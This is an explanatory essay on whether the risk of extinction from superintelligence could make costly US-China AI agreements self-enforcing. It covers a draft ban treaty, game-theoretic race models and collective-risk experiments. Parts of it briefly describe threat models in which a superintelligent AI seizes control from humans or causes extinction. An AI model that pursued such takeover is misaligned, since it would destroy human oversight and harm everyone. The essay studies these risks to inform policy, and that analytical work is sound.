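# Does extinction-level risk motivate compliance with costly international AI agreements?

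## What would an international AI agreement ask of its members?

In an international AI agreement, governments accept common rules for how they and the companies inside their borders build and use artificial intelligence. The most ambitious proposals would have states hold back their most capable systems, and give up much of the money and military power those systems could bring, to lower an extinction-level risk. Such a risk is a chance that an event kills all humans or permanently ends human control of the future. Here the event is the arrival of superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody has built. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, explains that official American statements of 2026 use "super intelligence" much more loosely, for AI in general.

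Developers build AI models by running a training process that sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give a model a particular goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that such a system, once capable enough, could take control from humans and probably cause their extinction, either deliberately, to stop people from building rival systems, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Doubters question whether present methods lead to superintelligence. They also question whether outthinking people would be enough to gain power over them, since the system would still need factories, electricity and human cooperation, and developers may find and repair its faults long before it could do without those things. Britain's AI Security Institute,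 a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than humans' ability to control them, but called itself "highly uncertain", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times.

### From hotlines to bans

Proposals differ mainly in how much a member gives up. Members give up the least under incident notification, in which one government warns another when an AI system does something dangerous, such as breaking into foreign computers, so that the other government does not mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and China agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A state that uses the channel loses some secrecy and may be embarrassed. Shared testing requires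 members to give up a little more, because a government has to reveal something about how it examines advanced models before their release.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, which would put more of the burden on companies. It has four principles, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*: humans keep control of AI systems and can intervene, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and the public shares in the benefits. A company could satisfy all four and still train a larger model every year. Even so, Krasodomski (2026) notes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain cannot deliver such a deal without the two leading AI powers.

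A coordinated slowdown would place a serious burden on members. They would agree on a pace of development, for instance by capping the computing power used for new models or by delaying each new generation until it has been tested for safety. IBTimes UK reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, included measures to manage the pace of development in the principles for legislation he published in November 2026. A company that slows down loses revenue, and the leading state has to trust that the state behind it is not using the delay to catch up.

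A ban on superintelligence would ask the most of members. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it. A year later, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

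The agreements that the United States and China had reached by December 2026 require little of either country. One is an incident channel, which was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The other is an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which VOA notes does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The United States and nine partner countries have also signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains. None of these three arrangements commits any country to slow AI development.

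### A ban in full: the draft of November 2025

Scher and colleagues wrote a complete treaty text that shows in detail what a ban would require. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

Members would promise not to develop superintelligence by any means. The treaty would define superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it, members would also promise to avoid work that materially advances toward it. An unauthorised training run over the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the developers intended only to improve a chatbot.

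Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit computation instead. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step on a computer chip, and the draft sets these limits on the total that goes into training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, members may not train new models.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a member must report the run in advance, open its code and data to supervised review, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the spot.
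- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- People may go on using models that predate the agreement, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would hold new models well below the scale that leading companies had already reached. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit as a buffer against better algorithms, which keep getting more out of the same computation, and they call their numbers guesses that need further study.

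A hardware rule supports the training limits. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, though its owner could keep it. The threshold is low enough that cheating on the training limits with an unregistered cluster of legal size would be slow. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years.

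The research restriction is probably the most intrusive part for scientists. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run across scattered machines, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. An international technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid, and nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

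The treaty goes this far because limits on computation would weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, then after a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does at the start. The limits would have to keep falling until they covered ordinary home computers. A single discovery could also reduce the computation needed without warning. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold on its own.

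The treaty would bind states, and through them every company, university and individual in their territory. The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed, so countries such as India and France would be accepting rules that the other two could change without their consent. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty and could, as a last resort, use force to stop them from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want every country to join because they expect partial deals to gain little time. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a deal between the two countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

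The agreement would have no end date, and a halt might last decades. Members could lift the restrictions once researchers had, among other things, spent several years successfully solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people intend). A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, but it would first have to send away or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Withdrawing would be much harder than leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice.

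Scher and colleagues are fairly open about the drawbacks of an agreement. The world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. They also concede that a system for monitoring chips and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, although they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny. They call limits on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They accept these drawbacks because they believe the alternative is worse, but a government that thinks the danger is much lower could see them as reasons to refuse.

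### Joining a treaty and keeping it

An international AI agreement could fail at participation, if states do not join or later leave, or at compliance, if members do not do what it requires. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which most of the world's states have renounced nuclear arms, has had both kinds of failure. Participation failed when India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining, which broke no promise under the treaty, and when North Korea joined but later left. Compliance failed when Iraq's government secretly pursued a bomb while Iraq was a member.

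Making an agreement stricter can make governments less willing to join. Inspectors with wide access make cheating harder, but they also give a government with military secrets a reason not to sign. Vague and lenient rules attract members but barely constrain them. An agreement on superintelligence would need both demanding rules and near-universal membership.

### What two rivals stand to gain

A lower chance of extinction is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving the work to others. Many public goods can still be partly provided despite some free riding. If one country refuses to cut its carbon emissions, for example, cuts elsewhere still slow the warming. Superintelligence would leave less room for free riding if Scher and colleagues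 are right that one project anywhere could kill everyone, because a single holdout could then undo the efforts of all the others.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of the difficulty. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to State A and the second is its value to State B. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

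| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing ahead. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could each have had 3 by holding back. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

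Now suppose leaders on both sides come to believe that racing could kill their own people too, even if the other side holds back. Winning is then worth less to them, so let each 4 in the table fall to 2. If B holds back, A now prefers 3 to 2 and holds back too. If B races, A still prefers 1 to 0 and races. This is a coordination game, in which each side prefers restraint only if it expects restraint from the other. Neither side now gains by exploiting the other's restraint, but mistrust can still lead both to race. A state would hold back whatever its rival did only if fear of extinction also lowered the payoff from racing against a racing rival from 1 to below 0, in which case it would hardly need a treaty.

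The difference between a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma matters because no outside authority can compel the United States or China to keep a promise; each has a veto in the UN Security Council. Any deal between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each keeps it out of self-interest. Joint restraint is self-enforcing in a coordination game as long as each side expects it of the other, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by breaking the deal unless something changes the payoffs.

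Scher and colleagues think the danger should be enough to motivate governments: "Even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate this." They take 10 per cent as a common expert estimate. Neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect this to change once leaders understand the risk. Even so, their draft agreement also offers members access to chips and backs its rules with inspections and penalties. If governments came to believe that extinction was a real possibility, would each have enough reason to join a costly agreement and comply with it, or would they need something more, such as proof that rivals are complying, payment for those who lose most, or punishment for those who cheat?

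## Can the danger of extinction make it rational to keep an agreement?

The main reason to think that extinction-level risk could make an AI agreement self-enforcing is that a government that secretly built superintelligence and lost control of it would perish along with everyone it cheated. By contrast, a government that cheats on a fishing treaty can usually keep what it gains. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, summarizes the opposing argument as "if we don't build it, then they will", with worse results, and disputes it. Several researchers have built small mathematical models to see which consideration should weigh more with a rational state.

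Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster if it wins. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. If both choose full safety, the stronger team wins. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting its safety to 0.7, and the stronger team can retake the lead by cutting its own to 0.85. Each cut gives the other team a reason to cut further, even though a disaster would leave every team with nothing.

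### When the cheat would die too

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. The first is that whichever state builds it first gains a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the racer. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to be defeated has good reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. Losing control of a system that could overpower every army would be terrible, and only a very sudden jump in ability would produce such a lead, which leaves little time to work out controls. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

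Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The lone racer's value is this low because it accounts for the dangers of war, lost control and a coup. Someone who thought those dangers were small would give the lone racer more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

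Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out where one game turns into the other. They write for RAND, an American research organisation, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for the danger. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of coming first, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls from 0.5 to x. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c:

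- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c, they are in a coordination game.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating then raises a country's expected payoff by 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the danger lowers it by more than 20, neither country gains by breaking a joint slowdown.

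But c doesn't affect the choice of a country whose rival is already accelerating. That country loses c whatever it does, and it still gains 20 by accelerating too. Even if c were a million, accelerating would be its best response. In this model, the danger can keep two countries cautious if both already are, but it gives neither a reason to slow down first if both are accelerating.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round and ordinary profits from AI until then. A country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. The threat works best when AGI is probably far off and a steady pace earns more in the meantime than a race. This weakens the hope that alarm will bring governments together, because alarm is likely to peak when superintelligence seems close and few future rounds are left to lose.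 Root (2026) is somewhat more hopeful, and suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, that adding existential risks that accumulate over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

### When defeat looks as bad as extinction

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state races despite knowing the danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The American government considers these outcomes equally bad, so it chooses the 10 per cent risk over the 20 per cent risk and builds.

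The example assumes that defeat is no better than extinction, and people disagree about this. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. At the other extreme, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance in it.

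Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that states will race even if they think extinction far worse than defeat. He considers the moment when a state could release its system. The system is safe with probability π and then brings a prize V to the state that released it. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. Building it costs I, and the state that comes second gets roughly none of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

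- for the state that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the state that waits: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. If π is 0.5, D is 10 and I is 1, deploying beats waiting once the prize is worth more than 2. But deploying has a negative expected value until the prize is worth 12, so a state deploys at an expected loss for any prize between 2 and 12. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling D to 20 widens the range to between 2 and 22 without deterring any state. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

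Tan gets this result by explicitly assuming that the rival will deploy if the state does not. He models a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues ask whether the race has to start. If an agreement convinced each state that the other would not deploy, each would compare an expected loss from deploying with no loss from holding back, and would hold back for any prize below 12. Tan's suicide region is therefore also the range in which two states would gain most from a treaty they both believed in. He has shown that fear of catastrophe cannot stop a race once each side expects the other to deploy, which agrees with Abraham and colleagues.

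Tan also has a more troubling result, in which fear of extinction makes the race worse. Suppose each state thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. With D at 10, building first seems to spare the world an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. This is more than the cost of building, so the state would race even if there were no prize. Greater fear of extinction gives it a stronger reason to build first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and by Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

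In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how much the winner of a race would gain. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint gives each state 3, a joint race gives each 2, and a lone racer gets 4 while the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1, because racing shortens the time for safety research and adds several dangers, such as a takeover by AI, misuse by whoever controls it, and preventive war. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma after this change, but it stops being one when they also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. They argue that the leader might never dominate anyone, since rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centres or stay close behind.

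With those numbers, a lone racer does as well as it would under joint restraint. Against a racing rival, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters and that extinction may be much worse than the numbers imply. They do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they find such certainty unrealistic. In July 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, and a state that races persuades others to race.

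### A model with four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explicitly models how bad a catastrophe would be. It allows a disaster to be many times worse than total defeat, whereas in the 2016 model a disaster could be at most as bad. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and another author is Dung.

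Two states, a front-runner that is ahead in AI development and a laggard that is behind, each choose once between racing and a pause, meaning a halt or enforced slowdown. The model has these quantities:

- **P** is a state's chance of reaching superintelligence first if both make the same choice. It is 0.5 for equal rivals and rises with a state's lead.
- **s** is the chance that a racing state's system is safe. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state has no risk.
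- **σ** is technological uncertainty. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it governs how far a lead decides who wins.
- **B** is the boost a state gets from racing while its rival pauses, equal to (1 − s)/σ.
- **W** is the winner's advantage: how much better it is to reach superintelligence first and safely than to see a rival do so. It runs from 0 to 1.
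- **C** is the cost of catastrophe to each state, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.

A state that loses a safe race gets 1 − W. Its expected payoff is therefore:

(chance of winning) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (chance of losing) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

Here s₁ is the state's own safety and s₂ is its rival's. Each is 1 if that state pauses and 0.85 if it races. The risk depends only on which state wins. If the cautious state wins, nothing goes wrong.

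If one state races and the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to P/[P + (1 − P)e^(−B)], where P is its own chance in an even contest and e is the constant 2.718. The two choices then lead to one of four outcomes:

- **Both pause.** Catastrophe would be so costly that racing is not worth it for either state.
- **Both race.** Each fears the rival's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when the two are nearly level.
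- **Either is stable.** The two states are in a coordination game.
- **Only the laggard races.** The front-runner can afford to be careful, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues find which outcome applies by working out when a state would be indifferent between racing and pausing. A state keeps a mutual pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] · (1 − e^(−B)) · (1 − P) − 1

and it pauses even while its rival races if

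C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · (1 − P) − 1.

Both conditions are harder to meet when P is low, so a laggard needs a greater fear of catastrophe than a front-runner does.

### Two equal rivals

For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with P = 0.5, W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5. Roussel and colleagues do not state the thresholds below, which come from putting these values into the preprint's formulas. The first condition requires C ≥ 1.59, so a mutual pause holds if catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The second requires C ≥ 8.86, so pausing alone makes sense only if catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad.

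Both numbers are the chance of a safe win that a state gives up by pausing, divided by the risk of catastrophe it avoids. A state that breaks a mutual pause raises its chance of a safe win from 50 to about 69.5 per cent and the risk of catastrophe from zero to about 12.3 per cent. So keeping the pause is rational only if avoiding catastrophe is at least 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6, times as important to it as winning. A state that pauses while its rival races gives up about 24 percentage points of its chance of winning. The risk falls by less than 3 points, from 15 to about 12.3 per cent, because the rival will probably win anyway. For that pause to be rational, avoiding catastrophe has to be almost nine times as important to the state as winning.

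The same arithmetic gives one state's expected payoff at three levels of C:

| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, the state faces a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 3, it faces a coordination game. At C = 10, it does better by pausing regardless of what its rival does.

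Between 1.6 and 8.9, then, a state's choice depends on trust, and the amount it needs falls as its fear grows. At C = 2 a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will too. At C = 3 it needs to be 48 per cent sure, and at C = 6 only 13 per cent. Inspections that let each side see the other pausing would help most near the bottom of the range. (Economists have tested in laboratories whether people really manage to coordinate in such games.)

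The model sets W = 1 and counts total defeat as zero, so C measures how much worse extinction is than defeat. If C is more than nine for both states, both pause without a treaty. Whether it is that high depends on how bad a state thinks defeat would be. C is enormous for someone like Compton, but the American government in Katzke and Futerman's example thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction, so its C is zero and it races.

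A smaller advantage for the winner also makes keeping the agreement more attractive. If the loser of a safe race kept 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the two break-even values would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2, so that racing improves a state's odds by less, would lower them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important assumption for a treaty is probably that a mutual pause still ends with a winner. Two pausing states carry on carefully toward superintelligence, and one of them gets there at no risk. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would stop both, perhaps for decades. Suppose a pausing state really stops, so that a lone racer is sure to win, and each state values the world without superintelligence at the same 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a mutual halt then holds only if C is at least about 2.3. Halting alone never makes sense,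 however large C is, because the state gives up any chance of winning and the risk stays at 15 per cent. The 8.9 figure depends on a pausing state still having an 18 per cent chance of coming first. For a real halt, the model of Roussel and colleagues gives the same result as those of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues, which is that once the rival is racing, the risk of catastrophe is the same whether or not a state halts and so doesn't affect its choice.

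A state racing alone has less reason to hurry, so it might take more care. If the risk from a lone racer were 10 per cent instead of 15, halting alone would make sense at a C of about 8.5. Abraham and colleagues likewise note that their results could change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

Both states in the model also have the same value of C, and both know it. Suppose instead that one government puts C at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The second government races whatever the first does. If the first realises this, it races too, because racing gives it −0.03 and holding back gives it −0.19. One doubtful government is therefore enough to start a race. Neither can be sure how much the other fears extinction, because a government that plans to cheat can give the same speeches about it as one that is truly afraid.

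The game has two players and one round. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a stable pause less likely. They also note that the loser of a race might later build its own superintelligence, which would add a risk that their formulas omit. More rounds could help, since a state could respond to cheating by racing later, but only if it detected the cheating before the rival finished.

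Finally, the model treats each state as a single decision-maker weighing its long-term interests. Roussel and colleagues give the example of American presidents, who may make short-term choices that are bad for the country because their party has to win an election every four years. A president could believe that C is well above 8.9 and still put off a costly pause until after the election.

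## What do groups do in experiments when all must pay to avert a disaster?

Researchers can use game theory to work out when restraint is in someone's interest, but people don't always act in their own interest, and they have to guess what others will do. Since 2008, researchers have studied how people behave in this situation by giving small groups of volunteers real money and telling them they will lose much of it unless the group gives up enough of it in time. Most of these researchers had climate change in mind. Their games resemble an AI agreement in that no player can prevent the disaster alone and every player would rather have the others make the sacrifice.

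*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that most later experiments build on. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They played anonymously and could not talk to one another, but after each round they saw what each player had paid. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the students kept whatever money they had left. If it held less, each of them lost everything with a probability of 90 per cent, or of 50 or 10 per cent in other versions. The €120 target was a threshold, so a group that fell just short had given up its contributions without reducing its risk.

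In the 90 per cent version, if all six students paid €2 a round, they would reach the target and keep €20 each. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €4. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. In the 50 per cent version, students could expect to keep €20 each whether they all paid €2 a round or all paid nothing, and one group in ten reached the target. In the 10 per cent version, students would do better on average if nobody paid, since each could then expect to keep €36, compared with an average of €20 if the group reached the target.

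A student could lose at most €40, and averting that loss cost €20, so a 10 per cent risk did not justify paying. Scher and colleagues' claim that a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt depends on extinction being many times worse than the losses from a halt.

The failures in the 90 per cent version, where half the groups failed to coordinate, are harder to explain. The economist Scott Barrett (2011), in *Avoiding disastrous climate change is possible but not inevitable*, argues that "it is possible for people to be individually rational and collectively foolish." The students were in a coordination game, in which the best choice depends on what others do. A student whose partners pay nothing only loses money by paying, while one whose five partners each pay €20 does best to pay the last €20. So it makes sense to pay only with some assurance that enough others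 will, and the students had none.

### Does talking help?

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, says that the ban on communication was almost surely the main cause of these failures. He then considers a treaty under which the six players pay €20 each. If one pulls out, the other five do best to pay only €84 between them, which leaves a gap of €36. The sixth player can fill the gap and keep €4, or refuse and face a 90 per cent chance of losing all €40, which also leaves €4 on average. If the sixth player fills the gap, the other five keep €23.20 each. Pulling out therefore costs the sixth player €16, so the treaty is self-enforcing.

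That result depends on the five being able to commit to stopping at €84. It also depends on the sixth player choosing to pay the rest, even though that player would do just as well by refusing, which would cost the other five nearly everything. If the five are nervous, they might well pay the full €120 themselves, and the sixth player would then profit by pulling out.

There is modest direct evidence that communication helps groups avoid disaster. Barrett's 2011 commentary discusses an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, who used the same game with a 50 per cent risk and had a computer make everyone pay €2 in each of the first three rounds. In some groups, members had unequal amounts of money. Among the equal groups, five of ten avoided disaster without communication, and seven of ten did when players could announce non-binding pledges. Barrett expected pledges to help much more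 at a 90 per cent risk, where players have more to gain from coordinating.

In the experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), players who could share their mood and expectations did better, even in culturally mixed groups. Genuine free riders ignored the messages, so the improvement came from cooperative players, who were more willing to keep paying after their group had fallen behind.

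### Known and unknown thresholds

All these students knew exactly how much their group had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this, or don't know how bad the disaster will be. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. The instructions never mentioned climate change. The rules were:

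- Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, and could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Each also had a reserve of €20, which could cover losses but not buy chips.
- Every chip in the pool earned each of the ten students €0.05, whoever had bought it.
- If the pool fell short of the threshold, every student lost a further sum.
- Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which bound nobody. The students then all bought their chips at the same moment, and did so only once.

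Ten groups played each of four versions, after five practice rounds with changing partners. In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 (impact uncertainty). In a third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips (threshold uncertainty). In the last, the students knew neither the threshold nor the loss. A computerised spinning wheel picked the unknown values afterwards, with every value equally likely.

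Every group would be better off buying safety. With a known threshold, 15 chips from each student would secure it, and everyone would finish with €32.50. With an unknown threshold, the group would need 200 chips to guarantee safety, so everyone would have to spend the full €11, but they would still finish with €30 each. If nobody bought any chips, everyone could expect to finish with €16.

| | Both known | Loss unknown | Threshold unknown | Both unknown |
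|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups sure to avoid disaster | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average proposal for the group (chips) | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average pledge per student (chips) | 14.7 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Average payment per student (chips) | 15.1 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster 18 times out of 20, and they did no worse when they didn't know the size of the loss. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four had an 80 to 93 per cent chance of disaster, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

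The students who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but paid about half as much. Among the 200 students who knew the threshold, 98 per cent paid at least what they had pledged. Only two paid far less, and each caused their group to fail. Among those who did not know it, about four in five paid less than they had pledged. Roughly a third bought nothing, and slightly more bought only the ten cheap chips, for €1 in total. If all ten members of a group had done that, disaster would still have been certain.

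Barrett and Dannenberg asked the students why they had made their pledges. Most of those who knew the threshold said they wanted to signal what they would really do and to build trust, while most of those who didn't know it said they wanted to get their partners to pay. Confusion doesn't seem to explain the failures, because the students' guesses at the unknown threshold averaged between 150 and 154, close to the true midpoint. Appetite for risk doesn't seem to explain them either, since cautious students behaved much like the rest. Few students felt badly betrayed afterwards, perhaps because they had not expected their partners to keep their word.

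Pledges were equally easy to make in all four versions, but students reliably kept them only when doing so was in their own interest. This bears on how much a government should rely on another government's promises.

### How narrow must the uncertainty be?

The price of a chip explains the failures. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the pool stands at 149, the next chip costs at most €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip bought inside that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Adding the €0.05 that every chip earns, a €1 chip returns €0.20. Not knowing the threshold therefore turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which a €1 chip is worth €2 to the ten students together but each of them does better by leaving it to someone else.

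If that is right, narrowing the range should help, because each chip then removes more of the risk. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five versions of the same game, with 100 students in each. Barrett and Dannenberg calculated that buying the last €1 chip stops being worthwhile once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. The return on a chip in the table below follows from the rules of the game.

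| Threshold (chips) | Return on a €1 chip inside the range | Groups sure to avoid disaster | Students who paid at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches it | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, success disappeared. Barrett and Dannenberg stress this sharp break, which their theory had predicted. But trustworthiness declined more gradually. Even in the 145 to 155 version, where paying in full made sense for each student if the others did too, six groups in ten still risked disaster, with at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. Slight uncertainty about the threshold can apparently weaken trust before it changes anyone's incentives.

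An unknown threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone, White and Newell cite an earlier experiment in which groups contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold. Fear of crossing an unknown threshold does lead people to contribute more, but not enough to avert the disaster.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

In real life, people may learn more about a danger while they are dealing with it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this situation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played the ten-round game of Milinski and colleagues, with proposals and pledges added before the first and sixth rounds. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through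 the game the researchers unexpectedly announced a narrower range to some of these groups.

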